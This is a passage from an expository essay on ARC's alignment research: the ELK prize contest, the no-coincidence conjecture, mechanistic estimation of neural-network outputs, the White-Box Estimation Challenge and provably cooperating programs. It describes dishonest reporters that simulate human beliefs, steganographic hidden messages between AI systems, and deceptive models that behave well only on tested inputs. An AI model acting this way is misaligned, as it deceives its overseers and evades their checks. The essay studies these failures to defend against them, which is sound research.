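where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Complexity could be the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same error, so training selects the simpler one.

The breaker responds with a predictor much larger than the human model. The human simulator depends only on the human model, so its complexity doesn't change, but the dictionary becomes more complex because each entry now has to describe a more complicated part of the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, the entry for "person" has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a person.

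Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people see only how many cells are alive in each large block, but they have learned to recognise objects by their behaviour, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that its complexity grows more slowly.

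Suppose an object of *c* cells adds *c* units of complexity to the direct translator and 10√*c* units to the human simulator. With 25 cells, the direct translator is simpler, at 25 units against the human simulator's 50. With 10,000 cells, the direct translator has 10,000 units and the human simulator has 1,000, so training selects the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

The builder could object that the physical world is finitely complex, so the dictionary cannot grow forever. Christiano and colleagues agree, and admit that their physics example is not very realistic. But they think translation could already be quite complex for existing AI models, whose inner workings are hard to follow, so the breaker wins the round.

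The builder can then penalise computation time instead. The human simulator has to work everything out from the video, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Looking things up may also be slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables, but reusing the predictor's work might still save time. To win this round, the breaker has to offer a counterexample which assumes that the human reasoning is fairly easy to simulate. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than their others and could not rule out that somebody would find training questions hard enough to defeat it.

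Another strategy penalises reporters for relying on the last stages of the predictor's calculation. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while the human simulator seems to need the finished video. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and then may or may not steal it. Once the camera is rigged, a person is certain to think the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided, so the human simulator can answer before the direct translator.

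### The rules of the contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* set out the rules and a deadline of 15 February. Entrants played the builder. To win, a proposal did not have to solve ELK, but it had to handle every counterexample ARC had described, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the situation. The announcement listed nine features of the difficult situations. For example, the predictor might be far larger than the human model but still have a short description, and after some kinds of tampering there might be no further action that would reveal that anything was wrong.

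ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that met this standard. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to refute. Entrants could also win prizes for new counterexamples or for clarifying the problem. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to answer. ARC warned that the rules "aren't fully precise" and that it would award prizes at its discretion.

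ARC paid for ideas it already had because it also wanted to recruit. In *Consider trying the ELK contest*, Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, encouraged people to enter and wrote that the contest existed mostly to find potential researchers for ARC, which then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. He liked that entrants could make a single move in a game and had several examples to follow, but warned that they would be working on "a pretty vaguely defined problem" and would probably spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

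The contest was only partly an open collaboration. ARC answered questions in public, and entrants could publish their ideas but submitted their entries in private documents. In Polymath1, by contrast, participants saw each other's proposed lemmas as soon as somebody posted them.

### How the proposals clustered

By 14 January, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 30 proposals from 25 people. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards for these, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded a total of $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but gave no prize of $50,000.

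The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90 per cent of the proposals into families and gives a possible failure for each family. The table shows the families with named prizewinners. A team counts as one entry. Karnofsky appears in two families, although he could not receive a prize because he was a board member.

| Strategy | Entries named | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
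| Train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI | 16 | The reporter hides messages to the other AI in its answers |
| Penalise reporters that depend on many parts of the predictor | 6 | Predicting what a person will believe may take fewer parts than finding the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors | 3 | A predictor may start to work in a new way that is easier to handle by simulating a person |
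| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The best compression may itself simulate a person |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's states are similar | 1 | A small change in the state may stand for a large change in the world |
| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state, then check its answers | 1 | The reporter may treat the alteration as a coded instruction |

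More than half of the named entries belong to a single family. ARC reported that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. It also reported that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but it did not identify them, so it is hard to judge how much the public added.

The private submissions probably account for some of the repetition. In a Polymath thread, the second person to think of an idea could have read the first person's comment and tried to improve on it. The entrants had also all started from the same report, including its examples and its advice on which directions looked promising. The repetition is therefore only weak evidence that a large group would run out of ideas about ELK.

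Marks is the only person credited with the similar-states strategy, which shows how much a proposal could add even if it failed. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in its place. In a series of attempts, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record the movement. The last two attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way, but the human simulator abruptly changes its answer from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise abrupt changes in the answers when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

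ARC replied that the predictor might store its information as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter would also have to change its answers abruptly. The counterexample does not rule out a better measure of similarity, though ARC had not found one.

### From honourable mention to prize

The most popular strategy relies on the idea that honest answers are useful. *ELK contest submission*, by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, proposed a version in which the model must use the reporter's output to make its predictions. A reporter that says only what a person would believe leaves out information about what really happened, which should make the predictions worse.

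A dishonest reporter could still pass on the information by hiding it in its choice of wording, which is called steganography. For example, it could write "the diamond is safe" to tell the other AI one thing and "the diamond's safe" to tell it another. Twenty such choices can distinguish more than a million messages. ARC thought a reporter could nearly always do this, so a proposal that failed in this way received only an honourable mention.

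Some entrants restricted the wording of the answers and required them to be consistent with each other. The reporter then has to hide its message in its choice among consistent stories about things people cannot observe, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC doubted that the reporter could always do this. It considered the counterexample a substantial extra assumption and awarded these proposals prizes.

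The difference between $1,000 and at least $5,000 therefore depended on how much ARC thought a counterexample assumed. An entrant who disagreed had no independent way to settle the matter. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* answers the harder counterexample by training several agents together, and predicts that they would all settle on the ordinary human meanings of the answers. ARC could equally predict, also without proof, that they would settle on a code.

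ARC acknowledged that its judging involved many "fuzzy judgment calls", slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and probably plenty of mistakes that it did not have time to correct. It also warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### What newcomers could contribute

Karnofsky's own entries are evidence that non-specialists could take part. He had almost no formal technical education and estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours in total, including reading the report. ARC said it would have awarded his proposals $15,000 if he had been eligible. But he was not a typical outsider, because he had often discussed AI safety with Christiano and had asked many questions about a draft of the report.

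Other people's accounts are consistent with this. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the report, guessed that somebody with her background who started from the finished text would need about 20 hours for an even chance at a $5,000 prize. A researcher with a strong background in computer science and alignment needed about five hours to learn the report and another hour to produce a proposal and a counterexample to it. One winner had been on LessWrong for only about a month.

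There is also some evidence that participants built on each other's ideas. One recipient of an early prize, for a proposal that predated the contest, credited an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. The recipient estimated that they would have been about half as likely to have the idea without it. They suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize money, based on the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what each person adds over every possible order of contributing. Assuming Viteri's comment was worth nothing by itself, it adds nothing when it comes first and half the value when it comes second. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

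Readers made smaller contributions in the comments on the announcement. One noticed that a sentence in the report named the wrong reporter, and the text now names the right one. Another pointed out that the counterexample with the rigged camera seemed to need tampering in the training data, and offered a version that didn't. This is close to what Gowers asked for in 2009, a short remark that improves somebody else's argument.

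But these examples show only that newcomers could learn the game, not that they advanced the problem. Karnofsky did not think his proposals were substantive progress on alignment, but he believed he had achieved his aim of understanding the report well enough to find small faults in it. Some winners were also already close to the work. Christiano and colleagues had thanked both Karnofsky and Carl Shulman for discussions about the report, and Ramana Kumar had already won a prize for an earlier proposal.

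The contest did not produce a solution to ELK, and ARC described a possible failure for every family of winning proposals. A solution is a demanding standard for a six-week contest, since most contests also leave the best-known open problems in mathematics unsolved. But because even the winning proposals had possible failures, the number of prizes is little evidence of how close anyone came to a solution.

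### Who can check a counterexample

A single counterexample refutes an ELK strategy, just as it refutes a conjecture in mathematics, but ELK counterexamples are harder to check. Anyone can confirm in a minute that rock, paper, scissors is commutative and not associative, which refutes the conjecture that every commutative operation is associative. To check an ELK counterexample, a person has to decide whether the situation is possible, whether training would produce the bad reporter in that situation, and whether the model really has information that contradicts the reporter's answer.

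The second question sometimes has a fairly exact answer. In the Game of Life example, the assumptions about how the two reporters grow determine which one eventually becomes simpler. The first question is harder. ARC was unsure whether the counterexample to compressing the predictor's state was computationally feasible, but used it as a further pessimistic assumption. By contrast, a mathematician who was unsure whether a proposed object existed would not yet have a counterexample.

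ARC also excluded some cases that are clearly possible, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues set these cases aside because they expected realistic training methods to prevent them. This is reasonable, but it means somebody has to choose which possible failures the strategy must avoid, and in the contest ARC made that choice.

Christiano and colleagues write that until somebody solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter" of what the model knows "is human judgment". They argue that this makes little practical difference, because existing strategies fail in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knows. The diamond example supports them, since few people would deny that a predictor has the relevant information if it correctly tracks a theft and uses that information to predict the footage. Most of the uncertainty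 in the contest was about whether a situation was plausible and how much it assumed.

Christiano and colleagues compare their method to proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. The comparison works better for rejecting strategies than for accepting them, because a strategy survives if nobody has found a counterexample, and in mathematics that would make it only a conjecture. ARC intended to test such a strategy in practice before relying on it.

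People outside ARC could learn to apply its counterexamples. When a commenter proposed rewarding the AI for thinking in human concepts, another replied, with some hesitation, that the report already covered this. The restriction might make the predictor worse, and ARC wanted a strategy that would not put its users at a disadvantage. Outsiders found new proposals harder to judge. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies within two hours, found this suspiciously easy, and hesitated to submit them for fear of having misunderstood the problem. Entrants could email ARC for an opinion, which it would give if it had time.

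Part of the difficulty was that few of the techniques were written down. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* notes that both the ELK report and Christiano's essay leave out what a researcher does beyond proposing solutions and looking for counterexamples. A reader of Christiano's essay asked how to tell when a story of failure is convincing enough, and he answered that he fills in details until he either finds a contradiction or becomes fairly convinced that the story is plausible, sometimes for heuristic reasons. An experienced researcher may do this well, but a stranger cannot easily verify the result. In 2026, Anthropic still cited eliciting latent knowledge as an alignment task that is hard to supervise, unlike work where success can be measured with an objective benchmark.

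### What remains of a refuted proposal

When mathematicians refute a lemma, they get a counterexample they can keep using, and the same is partly true of ELK. ARC added each new counterexample to the ones that later entrants had to answer, and one counterexample could rule out many proposals. For example, several entrants proposed detecting a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. ARC replied that the simulator might be too thoroughly scrambled for anyone to recognise, and the same counterexample also applied to two other proposals, which used a different penalty.

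Researchers could also build on refuted strategies. In *ELK Shard Theory*, Mini and Bousfield started from the idea of training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors and added a way to keep the reporters honest as they grow. ARC hoped to combine penalties that had failed separately. A penalty on computation time, for instance, still makes a bad reporter's task harder in some situations.

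Such a penalty is harder to build on than Polymath5's reduction. The reduction was a theorem, so Tao could start from it, and his own argument did not affect whether it was true. A researcher who adds a second penalty to an ELK strategy has to check the whole combination again, because training may now produce a bad reporter that neither penalty would have produced alone. Christiano and colleagues were also sceptical of research that assumes one part of ELK is solved while working on another, because they thought the hardest difficulties could be left out of both parts. That makes it hard to divide the problem among strangers, even if they all accept the same counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center later centred its approach to ELK on a problem about formalising a kind of mathematical reasoning.

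## From eliciting latent knowledge to formal conjectures and a scored contest

The ELK contest was about how to train an honest reporter. In its later work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts by asking why a model's outputs look good. ARC hoped that a tool for analysing the model could tell a predicted video of the real diamond from one of a photograph taped over the lens, even when a person watching could not. ARC researcher Michael Winer describes this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in his June 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. To build such a tool, ARC needed a mathematical account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour.

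### Heuristic arguments

A proof is one kind of explanation, but mathematicians also have good reasons to believe things they cannot prove. For example, about 1 in 13.8 of the numbers near a million is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 1 time in 190. This estimate falls so slowly for larger numbers that it predicts infinitely many twin primes.

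The presumption of independence is wrong here, but people can correct it. If n is a prime near a million, it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 1 in 95. Taking divisibility by 3 into account lowers the estimate to about 1 in 127, because n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time when n is not a multiple of 3. Such an argument is called heuristic. Pointing out a relationship it left out can change its conclusion, which cannot happen to a correct proof.

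In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general framework for such estimates. Outsiders could propose one, but the question had no precise criterion for success, so someone would have had to judge whether the framework gave sensible estimates in enough cases.

### A formal version of Gowers's principle

The next step drew on a paper by Gowers about why mathematicians believe unproved statements. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. But if the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of it, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics happens for a reason.

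Researchers at the Alignment Research Center formulated a precise version in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates that turn strings of bits into other strings of the same length. Different inputs always give different outputs. In the conjecture, the strings have 3n bits, and a circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

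According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of what it receives), and meets two conditions:

1. For every C that has property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such advice exists.

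Property P is the outrageous coincidence. With n = 3, the strings have nine bits, and 2^6 = 64 of them end in three zeros. If the circuit rearranged strings at random, each of these 64 inputs would have a 7/8 chance of giving an output that does not end in three zeros. The chance that none of the 64 outputs ends in three zeros would be about (7/8)^64, or 0.0002.

For larger n, the chance is roughly e^(−2^n), or about 1 in 10^455,000 when n = 20. ARC's example of a random circuit has n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we would not expect any of them to have property P by chance.

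Some circuits do have property P, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns final zeros into final ones, which is obvious from its structure. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short piece of advice can point out, and that most random circuits have no such structure.

The advice does not have to prove that the circuit has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n thoroughly. Only 2^n scrambled strings then matter, and the chance that none of them ends in n zeros is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The verifier has to accept such circuits when they have the property, so it will probably also accept many similar ones that don't.

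### The versions ARC discarded

ARC's first version of the conjecture for circuits used a circuit with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is 1 for every input. This version failed for two reasons. Some natural kinds of random circuit, such as very deep ones, mostly give the same output whatever the input, so always getting 1 is not surprising. And if ARC chose a kind of random circuit without this defect, a verifier could try a few inputs and accept if every output was 1. For a circuit that behaves like a random function, twenty inputs would all give 1 only about one time in a million. The verifier would meet both conditions without any advice, so the conjecture would be true for a reason unrelated to explanations.

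In the second version, the circuit had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Testing a few inputs no longer works, because with n = 100 a random function outputs all zeros on only about one in 2^100 inputs, so finding no such output would be almost no evidence of the coincidence. But the first problem remained, because random circuits of this kind still do not behave like random functions. ARC moved to reversible circuits because computer scientists conjecture that deep random ones behave like random permutations.

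ARC had also tried a version about graphs, where the coincidence was that a graph had far more triangles than expected of a random graph. This version was true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt generalised the result to longer polygons and to permanents, which are quantities computed from a table of numbers. ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough and turned to circuits.

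A proof ended the search in Polymath1, but here a proof led ARC to replace the formal statement. ARC did so because its researchers wanted to learn whether explanations exist and had decided that the statement did not capture that question. Outsiders could check the proof, but they could not tell from the statement alone whether ARC would count it as an answer.

### What outsiders could do with the conjecture

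If the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, rather than 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a well-known unproven statement in complexity theory. It would mean that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC's researchers, like most computer scientists, think NP = coNP is false. They consider their weaker conjecture plausible, but say that many theoretical computer scientists disagree.

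Deciding whether a reversible circuit has property P is at least as hard as deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable, which is one of the hardest problems in coNP. Given any circuit C that turns n bits into a single bit, we can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that changes nothing if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when no x gives C(x) = 1, which means C is unsatisfiable. (A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly says "satisfiable" here.)

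Anyone who knows the definitions can check this argument and find the mistake without asking what ARC meant. Outsiders can also test a proposed verifier. If someone produces advice that makes it accept many more than 1 per cent of random circuits, others can run the verifier with that advice and confirm that it fails. In 2025 John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a paper proposing wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture.

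Such work might settle little if the conjecture is poorly stated. ARC's researchers write that they are "not wedded to our particular formulation" and would want to revise it if somebody found a verifier that met the conditions by a trick. A refutation might also expose only a flaw in the wording, though ARC thinks this is less likely than a trivial proof. If the conjecture were false for a deeper reason, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

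The other limit is that ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of set theory. A proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance, which may be impossible however unlikely such a coincidence is. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works. An open project could look for one, but it might never be able to announce a proof as Gowers did in March 2009. It might at most be able to report a verifier that nobody had managed to break, which is also the most an entrant could have achieved in the ELK contest.

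### Estimates that do not rely on sampling

ARC cares about circuits because it sees a trained neural network as a similar coincidence. The network makes far fewer errors than a random one, and ARC wants to know what structure explains this. A visitor recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ELK had made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on current models. By then ARC had organised its work around the more concrete question of how well one can predict a network's average behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

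People usually estimate an average by sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest. A mechanistic estimate is not allowed to assume this. Winer illustrates the difference with the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, their scores add up to 40, and sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might instead presume that both scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The unchecked numbers are then expected to add 0 to the total, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

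The presumption could be wrong, but Winer expects that some heuristic argument would then show why and correct the estimate. A deceptive model might behave well on every input that people try. A mechanistic estimate has an advantage for safety because it does not treat that good behaviour as evidence about other inputs.

ARC's matching sampling principle, which its researchers posed in 2025, is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. The version for random networks is that for any network design and degree of precision, there is a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on average. For trained networks, the estimator would also receive information about how training produced the weights. ARC's researchers have no precise definition of "mechanistic", so the principle as a whole is not yet a mathematical statement, but people can work on particular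 cases without settling the definition.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and four other ARC researchers (2026), covers one case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network made of layers of neurons. In the paper's main experiments, each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Wu and colleagues chose the weights at random. The task was to use one such network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs.

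For a single neuron this is easy. If its total follows a standard normal distribution, a formula gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, whereas an estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer exactly normal. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, which include the averages, the covariances and some higher-order quantities that measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes them, through to the output. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate, provided the network is wide enough.

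Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial function to their totals. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and equal computation, the error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

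The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the network's output showed whether a number exceeded 3, then estimated how often this happened. For events rarer than 1 in 5,695, sampling 5,695 inputs gives a worse estimate than guessing zero. With about the same computation, their method had a typical error below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695. ARC hopes eventually to estimate the chance of a catastrophic action in this way and to train models to reduce it.

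ARC's own researchers again reframed the problem, but the new question let them use much more existing work. Others had published formulas for the mean and variance of a neuron's output as early as 1999, and for covariances across layers by 2024. Wu and colleagues list further problems, such as matching sampling in very deep or narrow networks. Winer describes this kind of research as "extremely parallelizable". One academic could extend the work to transformers, the networks behind chatbots, and another could study a system from physics. This is close to the division into simpler sub-problems that Tao wanted in 2009. Winer thinks ARC's questions about real-world data still need too much background to hand to others.

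### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the estimation problem into a public contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The organisers, ARC and the contest company AIcrowd, compare these estimates with averages from a very large number of samples. AIcrowd multiplies the squared error by the fraction of the computing budget the program used, and the lowest score wins. The fraction has a minimum, above which halving the computation offsets doubling the squared error. The organisers base the final ranking on new networks to stop entrants from tailoring programs to particular ones.

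The announcement promised at least $100,000 in prizes, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the total to more than $150,000. The networks changed twice.

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Operations allowed per network | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10^10 | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10^11 | $50,000 |
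| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10^12 | $100,000 |

Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows with a power of the ratio in the fourth column. In the warm-up round, the best programs appeared to combine a version of ARC's method with trained networks. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But in Phase 1, where the ratio was four times higher, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then chose wider and shallower networks to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

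The Phase 1 outcome does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is about what algorithms exist rather than what entrants can find in six weeks. It does show that the score is a real check, because a kind of method that ARC had not expected to win ranked highly. In the ELK contest, ARC itself decided which proposals had failed. However, the target was fixed only within each round, and ARC and AIcrowd chose the Phase 2 target with the Phase 1 result in mind. That was reasonable, since ARC already knew its methods struggled with depth, but success in Phase 2 would provide little evidence about deep, narrow networks.

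AIcrowd had not announced final results for Phase 1 when it opened Phase 2, which has a deadline of 17 October 2026. The best account of what entrants did is *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by jamesrahenry (2026), who was one of them. jamesrahenry summarised the entrants' write-ups with the help of a language model, so the details are less reliable than an official report's would be. One entrant combined another team's published technique for saving computation with a published way of choosing sample points, and lowered the best published error by 29 per cent before the adjustment for computation. Two others posted theorems about the best choice of points within a day of each other. One of them proved that, in an idealised model of the networks, no fixed set of points of the same size with positive weights could do more than about 0.02 per cent better than the set they had used.

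These results worked as modules, as Gowers had hoped. Entrants could reuse a technique or a set of points without agreeing about alignment. The rules help because prizewinners must release their code under an open-source licence, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*. The methods that ARC cares about most also improved. jamesrahenry reports that a team reduced the error of one version of ARC's algorithm by 77 per cent by keeping a compressed form of the higher-order cumulants. The algorithm was still about eight times worse than a good choice of sample points on the same networks.

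A numerical score also has weaknesses. ARC warned that entrants could cheat by tampering with the program that counts operations. Two Phase 1 scores were far better than any published technique could explain, and the organisers removed them from the public leaderboard without saying how the entrants had achieved them. Entrants may also tune a program until it scores well without learning anything that applies to other networks.

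For this reason, a fifth of the main prize money in each phase goes to the best algorithmic idea instead of the best score. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards this share at its own discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling and finely tuned constants. ARC therefore still has to judge whether an entry improves understanding.

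The organisers encourage entrants to use AI systems. ARC writes that it can now make progress on some core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means repeatedly making changes that improve a score. It wants to be ready as AI systems get better at this.

### What the formal problems leave out

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that solving these formal problems would leave the hard conceptual parts of ARC's agenda unsolved. ARC drew attention to his sequence of posts on the obstacles it faces. Winer replies that the sequence predates much of what ARC now considers central. He says that work on concrete estimation problems has clarified the philosophical picture, which has led to more technical progress. If he is right, the conceptual and formal work are harder to separate than Matolcsi's objection suggests.

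ARC's researchers start with random networks because they think a trained network contains the same kind of disorder as a random one, plus the structure that training adds. Someone who cannot analyse the disorder alone would have trouble telling which parts of a trained network matter. This is a good argument for studying random networks first, but it does not show that the later steps are possible. Wu and colleagues' guarantees do not apply to trained networks, and Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to correct an estimate.

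Even a perfect estimator would leave other gaps. In the rare-event experiment, the event is a number exceeding 3, which a computer can easily check. Estimating how often an AI system would undermine human control first requires a definition of undermining control that is precise enough for a computer to recognise it. Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. Mechanistic anomaly detection has a similar problem, since nobody has turned looking good "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined conjecture. Winer's overview therefore supports much of Matolcsi's objection, although he is more hopeful about where the technical work will lead.

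In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director, evidently Paul Christiano, describes its plan as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The other is that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks, which he gives less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the plan fails, ARC may well know within 6 to 12 months.

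ELK was still unsolved in 2026. ARC was working mainly on estimation and had largely set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of its agenda closest to telling a real diamond from a photograph of one.

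## Programs that cooperate by proof: a shared formal language in agent foundations

ARC spent years turning a question about honesty into problems that a computer could score. About a decade earlier, agent foundations had produced a problem with a mechanical check, and people had worked on it in public. Around 2010, LessWrong users were asking when two programs that can read each other's source code would cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) turned those users' ideas into a small formal language for describing such programs. (Paul Christiano later worked on ELK.) Much of the LessWrong discussion is still online, so readers can see who contributed what.

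### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

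Now suppose each player instead submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns a move. DefectBot, which always defects, never gets 0, but two DefectBots get only 1 point each. People have known of a better program since at least the 1980s, LaVictoire writes in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2013 post announcing a preprint of the paper. This program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. But if one player adds a comment to their copy, the two CliqueBots defect against each other.

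A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does. If the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes. FairBot avoids this by searching for a proof, in a fixed formal system, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

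It is harder to see what FairBot does against a copy of itself, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. If both copies cooperate, each could have proved that the other does, whereas if both defect, neither could have found such a proof.

### Löb's theorem

The paper uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let □P mean "PA can prove P". □P is also a statement about numbers, because one can encode proofs as numbers. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then PA proves P.

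By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P. If P is "1 = 2", for example, □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency unless it also proves that 1 = 2.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard way to construct such sentences. Suppose PA proves □P → P.

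1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P", because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then PA can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof.
3. From these two steps, if L is provable then P is provable, and so P is true by the assumption.
4. Step 3 has established "if L is provable, then P". This is L itself, so L now has a proof.
5. Since L is provable, P follows from step 3.

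Suppose FairBot plays against a copy of itself, and let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot is written to cooperate if P has a proof, so PA can prove □P → P from the code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so both copies cooperate. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, because it depends on what the programs do rather than on their text.

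No similar proof leads to mutual defection. FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA, if consistent, cannot prove that any statement lacks a proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof in PA that some statement is unprovable would also prove PA's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Barasz and colleagues call FairBot a modal agent. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it or against simpler modal agents. The shared language of this work is provability logic, the rules for reasoning about □.

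### Settling a match level by level

With provability logic, people can find the result of a match between two modal agents without searching for proofs. They evaluate the agents at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, using the rule that □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every statement of the form □P is true there. Level 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything, and higher levels assume stronger and stronger forms of consistency. Each agent's real move is the one it settles on as the levels rise.

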